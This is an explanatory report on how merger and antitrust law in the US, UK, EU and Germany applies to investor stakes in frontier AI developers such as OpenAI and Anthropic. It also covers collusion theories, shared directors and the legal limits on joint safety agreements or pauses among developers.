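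### What investors have to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires buyers to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large purchases of voting shares, and then to wait, usually for 30 days. In 2026 the requirement generally starts at $133.9 million. Many investments in AI developers are far larger than that but are not subject to the requirement for other reasons.

| Purchase | Is a US filing needed? |
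|---|---|
| Voting shares, up to 10% of the company's total, solely for investment | No |
| Voting shares, up to 15%, by certain institutions such as insurers and mutual funds, solely for investment | Usually not |
| Voting shares, by an investor that wants a say in the company's decisions | Yes, above the dollar threshold |
| Non-voting shares | No |
| Notes convertible into voting shares | Not at purchase, but possibly before conversion |
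| Notes convertible into non-voting shares | No |

An investor qualifies for the 10% exemption only if it doesn't intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC treats nominating a director or competing with the company as a sign that the investor isn't passive. The limit applies to each company separately, so a passive fund could own 9% of every listed developer without filing.

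The hedge fund ValueAct relied on the exemption when it bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two rival oilfield-service companies that planned to merge. The Justice Department alleged that ValueAct meant to influence the merger and so should have notified the government before buying. ValueAct paid $11 million in 2016 to settle the case. The penalty was for failing to notify, and the settlement did not resolve whether one fund could legally own shares in both rivals.

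Amazon's notes convert into non-voting shares, and Anthropic also sold non-voting shares in its private placement, so neither investment would need an HSR filing. The agencies could still challenge the purchases under section 7, but they would have to open an inquiry on their own initiative. HSR filings are also confidential, so the lack of public reports about the placement doesn't show whether an agency has looked at it.

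From February 2025 the FTC also required a longer notification form, with more detail on minority investors, directors' other posts and supply relationships. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, so companies could use the old form after 19 March, according to Dvorak Law. BakerHostetler's *Federal Court Vacates and Sets Aside the New HSR Form* (2026) notes that the thresholds and exemptions stayed the same. The same investors therefore still have to file, but the agencies learn less from each filing.

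### The 2023 merger guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department explain how they apply section 7 in merger guidelines, which don't bind the courts. Guideline 11 of the 2023 version lists three ways a minority stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the company, compete less hard against it, or obtain its confidential information. The guidelines also state that common ownership and cross-holdings can weaken competition even if nobody intends it. Under Guideline 8, the agencies may examine a series of acquisitions as a whole.

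FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and the Justice Department took the same position. Either agency's leaders could revise them, but section 7 and the court rulings would still apply.

Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that Microsoft's roughly 27% stake in OpenAI is exactly what Guideline 11 describes. Emails from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI support part of this argument. In them, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but feared that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's. The emails are good evidence that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business, but they are little help in judging whether it wanted higher prices for AI models.

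Sharma also welcomes the FTC's reported scrutiny of Microsoft's AI and cloud practices. An inquiry into how Microsoft sells its products could lead to a case that does not challenge its stake in OpenAI.

### Control and influence in Europe

The European Commission can review a purchase only if it gives the buyer control, which EU law defines as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. A minority investor can have control if, for example, it can veto the budget or the appointment of senior managers. The companies' turnover, worldwide and in the EU, must also be high enough.

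In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a purchase that gives the buyer material influence, the lowest of three levels of control. A buyer has material influence if it can affect the company's commercial policy, even if it can't decide it. The CMA may look at any stake of 15% or more, and occasionally at smaller ones. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* gives two examples, a 15% stake in a dairy company in 2006 and Amazon's 16% stake in the delivery company Deliveroo in 2019. In both cases a board seat added to the investor's influence, and Amazon also supplied Deliveroo with cloud computing.

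The European Commission and the British competition authority treated the airline Ryanair's 29.8% stake in its rival Aer Lingus differently. The Commission blocked a full takeover but had no power to make Ryanair sell the shares it already owned, because those shares didn't give it control of Aer Lingus. The British authority ordered Ryanair in 2013 to cut its stake to 5%.

German merger law covers minority stakes that give an investor "competitively significant influence", a lower threshold than control. In 2008 the country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited the industrial group A-TEC from holding 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. Few other shareholders attended the annual meetings, so A-TEC could have blocked important resolutions. Google's stake in Anthropic is almost the same size but carries no votes, so the size of a stake alone is a poor guide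 to influence.

All three systems also require a sufficient connection to the country or region. When the CMA reviewed the AI partnerships, it had jurisdiction only if the developer had more than £70 million of UK turnover, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product in the UK and the deal increased that share. In January 2025, the UK raised the turnover figure to £100 million and added a test for very large companies that applies even if the two businesses don't overlap. Germany can review some deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, but only if the target has substantial operations in Germany.

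### Reviews of AI partnerships

The table covers the main reviews, including those involving two developers outside the five leading American ones: Mistral, which is French, and Inflection, an American start-up that made the chatbot Pi.

| Deal | Authority | Date | Outcome | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany | November 2023 | Not reviewable | Influence, but too few German activities when Microsoft gained it |
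| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission | April 2024, as reported | No formal review | No control |
| Microsoft and Mistral | UK | 17 May 2024 | Not reviewable | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK | September 2024 | Cleared after review | A merger, but little loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK | 27 September 2024 | Not reviewable | UK turnover and market share too low |
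| Google and Anthropic | UK | 19 November 2024 | Not reviewable | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany | 29 November 2024 | Not reviewable | Too few German users |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK | 5 March 2025 | Not reviewable | No increase in control |
| Microsoft and Mistral | Brazil | 2026 | Cleared, as reported | No control |

Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. It had no board seat or special veto and supplied only a modest part of Mistral's compute. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains how a supplier could gain material influence without owning shares. An exclusive contract for compute or distribution might make a developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier could affect its commercial policy.

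The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves the question of influence open. It records Amazon's $4 billion investment and its right to consult managers on significant business issues, but the analysis ends with turnover and market share. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* also discloses a right redacted from the full text. Amazon was to be told first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right might discourage other buyers, but it wouldn't let Amazon set Anthropic's prices.

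Google had similar consultation rights, and the CMA did decide whether they mattered. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found nothing in internal documents to suggest that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy or that Anthropic deferred to it. Contact between the companies was frequent but mostly technical. This is better evidence than a list of rights, because the CMA looked at how the relationship worked. The evidence covers only the period up to November 2024, before Google invested another $20 billion.

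Anthropic's UK turnover is probably now high enough to meet the £100 million threshold for reviewing a new deal, which is about 0.4% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. If Google's November purchase had given Google material influence over Anthropic for the first time, the CMA would have until about March 2027 to act, because it normally has four months after a deal is completed and made public. The CMA is unlikely to find that it did, because Google's shares carry no votes.

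In its March 2024 deal with Inflection, Microsoft hired almost all of the company's staff and licensed its technology instead of buying a minority stake. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the deal as a merger but finds that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, put little competitive pressure on ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) also considers it a merger, worth more than €400 million. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to review the deal but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves, according to a Commission statement quoted by TipRanks.

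Vaithyanathan (2026) reports in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered a review of the Inflection deal under a power to examine transactions below the usual revenue thresholds. CADE reasoned that the deal was in substance an acquisition.

### Why Microsoft and OpenAI escaped review

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most detailed public account of an investor's influence over a frontier developer. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but too much time had passed for the CMA to review how it acquired that influence. The CMA therefore examined whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, the ability to determine OpenAI's policy.

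The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced that episode without directing it. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the company didn't play a decisive role in choosing the new board.

The evidence on ordinary business decisions is more useful. Internal documents showed that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over its commercial policy. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's supply of compute affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a partnership with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the partnership didn't go ahead. But Microsoft let OpenAI make a deal with Apple, and OpenAI found new investors and sold products that competed with Microsoft's.

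OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. OpenAI said this early in a case it wanted to end, and the CMA didn't test the claim separately in its published decision. The CMA removed many details from its examples, so outsiders can't tell whether any example concerned prices.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It gave weight to a January 2025 change, made six weeks before the decision, that let OpenAI buy more compute elsewhere. The campaign group Foxglove said the outcome showed the CMA had been "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. Political pressure may have played a part, but the decision also follows from the legal test. Material influence means being able to affect a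 company's choices without always getting one's way, and Microsoft was in that position with OpenAI.

Germany had faced a similar timing problem. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* found that Microsoft gained significant influence by 2021 at the latest, when OpenAI did little business in Germany. By 2023 OpenAI had substantial operations there, but the authority didn't think the link had deepened. So an investor that gains influence early can keep it without a review as the developer grows.

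The European Commission considered only whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. It decided that Microsoft didn't direct the company, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024). None of these outcomes means that an authority found the partnership harmless. The CMA said that its lack of jurisdiction was not a finding that competition was safe.

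### Stakes judged one at a time

Each of these reviews concerned one investor and one developer. In Google's case, the CMA treated Anthropic's other investors as a limit on Google's influence, because some had similar consultation rights and might want different things. This reasoning is weaker when investors agree, as Amazon and Google might about selling Claude through their clouds. UK law lets the CMA treat investors as one if they act together to control a company, but not merely because they want the same thing.

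A regulator can also learn what one investor has agreed during an inquiry into another. The CMA learned of the rights in Google's October 2022 side letter with Anthropic only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

The effect of a stake depends on what else its owner holds. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the market, and each has its own founder, who holds 30% of the shares. A fund buys a 9% voting stake in one developer after another, and all other shareholders have tiny stakes. Once the fund owns shares in two developers, each of the two puts a weight of 0.083 on the other's profit, compared with 1 on its own.

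| The fund's purchase | Points added to the modified Herfindahl index | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 103 | 103 |
| Third | 206 | 310 |
| Fourth | 310 | 619 |

All four purchases are the same size, but the first has no effect and the last has the largest. For comparison, the 2023 guidelines presume harm from a full merger that adds more than 100 points to the ordinary index and leaves it above 1,800. The index in this market starts at 2,500. The agencies don't apply that presumption to the modified index, so the comparison indicates only the scale of the effect. If the fund were passive, it could make all four purchases without notifying anyone.

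The Inflection decision shows that once an authority finds that an investor influences a company, it can count that company's products with the investor's own. The CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. This helped bring the combined share of chatbot visits above 25%. Microsoft now owns part of Anthropic too, and if it had material influence there, the CMA could count Claude with ChatGPT and Copilot. But the CMA would probably not find material influence, because $5 billion at Anthropic's late 2025 valuation of about $350 billion would have bought only about 1.4% of the company.

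### Whether to widen the test

The European Commission proposed a wider test in 2014. It would have covered stakes of about 20% in a competitor, supplier or customer, and stakes between 5% and 20% that came with additional rights or links, such as a board seat or access to confidential information. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would fall into the lower band, and their commercial access might be enough to bring them under the test. Nvidia's 0.9% and a venture fund's 1% would be too small. The Commission dropped the plan after its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said in 2015 that the burden might be out of proportion to the problem.

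Vaithyanathan argues that authorities should be able to act while a developer's dependence on its investors is still forming, because its compute contracts and technical choices may be hard to undo later. More drastic proposals would bar cloud companies from building their own foundation models or chip designers from investing in AI developers. These bans would remove the conflict of interest but would also cut off some of the largest sources of money and compute.

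Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, has suggested smaller changes. According to Noerr, he would lower Germany's deal-value threshold from €400 million to €300 million and count a company's potential or future operations in Germany. The second change matters more for AI, since it could have brought the Inflection deal under review. But companies would have to guess how an authority would judge business that didn't exist yet.

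The British government has leaned towards more predictable rules. It promised in March 2025 to consult on clarifying the material-influence and market-share tests.

Opponents of wider review say it would catch many ordinary investments. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the Amazon inquiry partly because the CMA had identified more than 300 developers of foundation models. That number overstates the competition in frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. The lawyer Ronan Scanlan, quoted by Steptoe, warned after the Inflection decision that many companies might have to assess whether hiring staff counted as a merger. He suggested a "quick look" at the evidence before a full investigation.

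The objection is strong against a rule that covers every shared investor, because most investors that have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic hold stakes too small to give them much influence. Repeated waiting periods would also hurt a developer that raises money every few months. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to strategic investors with stakes of at least 5%, since few investors in each developer would be covered. But that rule would still miss a fund that built up a 4% stake in every frontier developer.

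## How the law treats coordination, shared directors and passed information

Competition law covers both share purchases and what investors and companies do afterward. A fund could buy 4% of every frontier developer without facing a merger review, but it would break the law if it then helped those developers fix prices. These cases usually depend much more on what people said to each other than on the size of a stake.

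### What an authority must prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty does much the same. Two developers that each decide alone to charge $10 for a million output tokens break neither law, even if one copied the other's published price. An authority has to show that they agreed, though the agreement can be informal or even unspoken.

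Recorded calls and written promises are rare, so American courts also accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas explained in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). A plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as a shared motive, private exchanges of prices, or decisions that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. Suppose two developers with idle data centres cancel planned price cuts in the same week. This would look suspicious because a developer with spare capacity normally gains from extra sales, and it would look more suspicious if both had just spoken to the same investor.

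Price fixing between competitors is illegal in the US regardless of its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires evidence of harm such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality.

Competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information even if they don't agree on a price. American courts apply the rule of reason to these exchanges too, and are most suspicious when the information is about current or future prices. EU law is stricter. If competitors tell each other what they intend to charge, the European Commission can usually fine them without proving that customers paid more.

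Competition law is harder to apply to a company that acts alone. The authority must normally show that the company dominates a market, or in the US that it is close to a monopoly, and that it used that position to shut out competitors or, in Europe, to exploit customers. This test fits a dominant chip supplier that punishes a developer better than a venture fund, which sells nothing in the market for AI models. But the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled FTC charges that it had invited its rival Budget to raise prices. An investor who proposed that two developers stop undercutting each other could face a similar case even if both refused.

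### When an investor carries the message

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors reach an understanding through someone they all deal with. Apple was such a hub when it opened its electronic bookstore in 2010. Five large publishers wanted to end Amazon's $9.99 price for bestsellers, and Apple signed similar contracts with them, assuring each that the others were joining. Prices rose, and American courts found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy, even though it was a retailer rather than a publisher. Apple paid $450 million to settle the resulting claims.

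An investor could act as the hub of a pricing agreement between two developers. It might tell the first that the second will keep its price at $10 if the first does, then take the first developer's answer back to the second. The plaintiff would have to show that each developer relied on the other's cooperation. If the investor only advised each developer to earn higher margins, it would be a hub with two spokes, but the competitors would have no agreement with each other.

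The law is less clear when an investor passes on a secret price. If an investor tells developer A what developer B plans to charge, and B never intended A to find out, B hasn't agreed to anything. The case for an agreement is much stronger if B gave the investor the price expecting it to reach A. A researcher could distinguish these situations using messages, but not using the two companies' prices alone.

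A go-between can be liable for taking part in a cartel even if it doesn't trade in the cartel's market. The EU's highest court established this in 2015, when it upheld fines totalling €348,000 on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for makers of plastic additives.

### Delivery Hero and Glovo

The closest precedent for a harmful cross-holding comes from food delivery. Delivery Hero, a German company, bought shares in its Spanish competitor Glovo in July 2018. Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025) puts the stake at 16%, which was not enough for control. Delivery Hero took sole control four years later.

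In between, the companies coordinated in three ways, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*. First, the investment contract barred each company from hiring certain employees of the other, and they soon widened this into a general agreement not to approach each other's staff. They also exchanged sensitive information about prices, costs, capacity and strategy. Finally, they divided up countries by removing the overlaps between their businesses, staying out of each other's markets and agreeing which of them would enter new ones.

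The European Commission fined Delivery Hero €223.3 million and Glovo €105.7 million in June 2025, according to Taylor Wessing. Both companies received a 10% reduction for admitting they took part, according to Bird & Bird's *Small Stakes, High Fines*. Wiggin's *European Commission delivers Hero and Glovo a €329 million fine* notes that this was the first time the Commission had punished the anti-competitive use of a minority stake.

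The Commission said that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself. The stake mattered because it gave Delivery Hero access to Glovo's information and influence over Glovo's decisions. The case is good evidence that a 16% stake can help two rivals stop competing. It doesn't measure the effect on meal prices, because the Commission treated the conduct as illegal by its nature and didn't have to prove an effect.

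Google's stake in Anthropic is a similar size, but the 2024 British inquiry found that contact between the companies was mostly technical. Nothing public suggests that they have divided customers, though ownership records would not show it if they had. The Commission opened the food-delivery case on its own initiative, using information from national authorities and its whistleblower channel, according to Reed Smith.

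### Texas v. BlackRock

The leading American case concerns outside investors with stakes across a whole industry. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Two more states joined in January 2025. The states allege that the managers used their shares in nine coal producers to reduce the supply of coal. Together, the three managers held about 25% to 34% of each of seven producers and smaller stakes in the other two.

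The states make three main federal claims. They argue that the managers broke section 7 of the Clayton Act by acquiring the shares and using them to weaken competition. They also allege that the managers made two agreements that would break the Sherman Act, one to press the producers to cut output and the other to make them disclose their future production. Several states added claims under their own laws, including one that BlackRock misled customers about funds it had marketed as having no environmental strategy.

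As evidence, the states point to climate initiatives that the managers joined. Members of one initiative promised to aim for net-zero emissions by 2050 across all the assets they managed. BlackRock and State Street then voted against some directors of coal companies, or withheld votes, over inadequate climate disclosures. Vanguard met with management at four of the companies. These votes and meetings are weaker evidence than an instruction to mine less would be, since a company can disclose its plans without changing them.

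The coal figures cover 2019 to 2022:

| Coal market | Change in price | Change in output, companies in the suit | Change in output, private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal coal, burned in power stations | +25.5% | −19.2% | Not stated |
| Coal from the southern Powder River Basin | +21.2% | −18.2% | +6.1% |

The private companies are a useful comparison because the three managers didn't own shares in them. But the result depends on the starting year. Output fell sharply in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and had risen by 2022. Coal had also been declining for decades. The managers called the states' theories "half-baked and untested", according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*.

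The Justice Department and the FTC backed the states in May 2025, in their first formal statement to a federal court on common shareholdings. They argued that the law protects most index investing and ordinary discussions about how a company is run, but not a manager's use of shares in competing companies to encourage output cuts across a market.

On 1 August 2025 the judge let almost all of the claims proceed. At that stage he had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that the managers did anything wrong. He called whether they had agreed with each other "a close call", because the states had no direct evidence. But he decided that the managers' membership in the same initiatives, their shared moral purpose and their shared financial interest were together enough for the case to continue.

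Three parts of the ruling matter for AI. An investor can break the law by using shares in competitors to reduce competition, though not merely by holding them, and can lose the exemption for passive shareholders just by trying. The judge declined to treat the alleged agreement as automatically illegal, because courts had little experience of agreements among investors about a different industry. The states will therefore have to prove that it harmed customers. Finally, he held that a good motive is no excuse.

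Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting it had broken the law. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Vanguard promised that for the next five years it would not threaten to sell shares to make a company act, and would vote and talk to companies solely to serve the financial interests of each fund's investors. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that Vanguard also agreed not to use its shareholdings to direct companies' strategies or to nominate directors.

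BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case. They argued that the link between their investments and household electricity bills was too remote, as Perera (2026) reports in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*. In early November 2026 the judge narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of electricity consumers, according to Jarvis (2026) in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. Democrats will take over as attorneys general in Texas and Iowa after that month's elections, and Koenig (2026) reports in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* that this could end the case.

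### Investors who ask for a slowdown

An investor campaign for slower AI development could look much like the conduct alleged in the coal case. Suppose three funds with shares in Google, Meta and Anthropic sign a public pledge to support a pause, write to all three developers and vote against directors who refuse. If the developers then released fewer models and prices rose, a plaintiff could describe the pledge as parallel conduct and the funds' concern about safety as a shared motive.

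The funds couldn't defend themselves by arguing that they had acted for the public good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. A universal owner's gains elsewhere in its portfolio wouldn't help much either, since American courts have generally refused to excuse harm to competition in one market because of benefits in another.

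The plaintiff would still face difficulties. The coal managers' combined stakes let them credibly threaten directors. The funds in this example could not, because founders control most of the votes at Meta and Google's parent, while a trust and the founders choose Anthropic's directors. Harm would also be harder to prove. Mining less coal directly reduces what customers can buy, but pausing training of a new model frees chips to serve existing customers. Prices might fall for a few months even if the pause deprived customers of a better model later.

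A single fund that asks each developer to slow down is safer under section 1 if it has no understanding with other funds. Its risk is greater if it tells each developer that the request depends on the other developers agreeing, because it could then become the hub of an agreement between them. Section 7 could apply in either case if the fund used its shares to press the developers. Vanguard has less freedom than the law gives other investors because its promises cover its American shareholdings in every industry, including listed AI developers.

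### Shared directors and observers

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids the same person from being a director or senior officer of two competing corporations at once. It requires no proof of an agreement or of harm, which makes it simpler to enforce. In 2026 it applies if each corporation has capital and retained profits of more than about $54.4 million.

The law allows companies to share directors when they compete in only a small part of their business. One exception allows this if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. For Alphabet, which had about $400 billion of sales in 2025, 2% is $8 billion. A company that large could therefore share a director with a specialist AI developer even if the two competed for several billion dollars of business.

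US agencies also apply section 8 to investors that put different people on the boards of competing companies. If one partner at a venture firm sat on OpenAI's board and another on Anthropic's, the agencies would treat the firm itself as the director of both. Courts have rarely ruled on this theory. The usual remedy is a resignation, often before anyone brings a case. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating the overlap between the two companies.

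Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, which suggests that it doesn't cover board observers. But the US agencies argued in January 2025 that a company shouldn't be able to avoid the ban by sending an observer, who hears much of the same information, and the law's purpose supports their view. Under either reading, an observer who passes one developer's plans to a competitor could help to create an illegal exchange of information under section 1.

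Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress for the role to be unnecessary. It lost a formal source of information about OpenAI but kept its commercial ones. Apple had reportedly been about to send an observer too, after agreeing to build ChatGPT into its devices, but didn't take up the role. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead. Neither Microsoft nor Apple publicly cited competition law, but scrutiny is a plausible reason, since American and European authorities were examining Microsoft's links with OpenAI and the two observers would have brought competitors into the same boardroom.

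### Musk v. OpenAI and requests not to fund rivals

An investor can also harm competition by refusing to back a company's rivals. In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Musk, who was already suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit, added a claim that this was an illegal boycott. He also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken section 8 by sharing a director, Reid Hoffman, and by having a Microsoft observer on OpenAI's board.

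A promise from one investor to one developer would normally fall under the rule of reason, so Musk would have to show that it left rivals short of money. The claim would be much stronger if the investors had also agreed with each other not to invest in xAI.

The FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 10 January 2025. They explained the law on boycotts and shared directors but took no position on whether the allegations were true. They also argued that a director's resignation doesn't automatically end a section 8 claim, because the company could later appoint another shared director.

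OpenAI denied that it had imposed a general ban on investors funding rivals. Altman said in the litigation that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. A rule like that limits what a shared investor can pass on, so it may protect competition as well as OpenAI. A ban on funding rivals would also reduce the number of shared investors, but it would make it harder for competitors to raise money.

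In March 2025 the judge denied Musk an injunction because he hadn't met the high standard of proof for one. The court tried his claims about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose first, so the 2026 trial did not settle whether the request to investors was legal. Any ban seems to have had little practical effect, since xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024, two months after the report, and many investors have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

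### When developers may agree on safety

Developers can agree on a good deal of safety work without breaking competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation and four dangers: agreements that restrict output, fix prices, divide markets or reveal sensitive information. The danger depends mainly on what the developers stop doing and what they learn about each other.

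| What developers agree to do | Main competition problem | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test each other's models | They may learn about unreleased products | An independent tester passes on only the safety results |
| Report accidents and near misses | Reports may reveal customers or launch dates | Remove commercial details |
| Pool compute for safety research | They may learn each other's spare capacity | An outside body allocates the chips |
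| Adopt a common safety standard | It may shut out small rivals or become a limit on safety | Let anyone comply, and let developers exceed it |
| Pause if a model passes a danger threshold | Customers get fewer or later products | Each developer decides alone, or the government requires it |

Some of this cooperation already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information. According to Felstead, its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers and their largest strategic investors belong to the same organisation.

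A common standard is usually easy to defend if it sets a minimum. In 2021, however, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel engines. The carmakers had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required but assured each other that they wouldn't. Developers that agreed not to test their models for longer than the law required would be in a similar position. A shared investor could easily favour such an agreement, because it makes little profit when one of its companies wins customers from another through better safety.

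An agreement to pause carries the most legal risk because it restricts what developers sell. A court might accept a short pause to fix a specific danger if the developers could show that it was necessary and no wider than the danger required. An open-ended promise to train fewer models would be much harder to defend. In a 2023 proposal, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe several versions of a coordinated pause, from voluntary decisions under public pressure to a legal requirement. Those two extremes carry the least antitrust risk because neither requires competitors to make promises to each other. American law generally protects companies and investors that jointly ask the government to require a pause.

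The lack of guidance makes developers more cautious than the law may require. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they would allow. Instead, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that December. Felstead suggests new guidance and laws modelled on existing protections for joint research. Under one of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, registered research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and are liable only for actual damages, not three times that amount. The Act would help with joint testing, but it generally wouldn't protect a pause, which would be an agreement to restrict the members' other research.

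A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and states brought the lawsuit over coal.

The same tests apply if an investor arranges the agreement, but its involvement can change the evidence. An investor that pays for an independent testing body and receives only published results adds little risk. If it collects each developer's release schedule and proposes dates for a joint pause, it becomes a channel for sensitive information and possibly the hub of an agreement. The investor's finances can also be evidence. The judge in the coal case counted the managers' profits from higher coal prices as a possible motive, and a fund with stakes in every developer that paused could face the same argument if the developers' margins rose.
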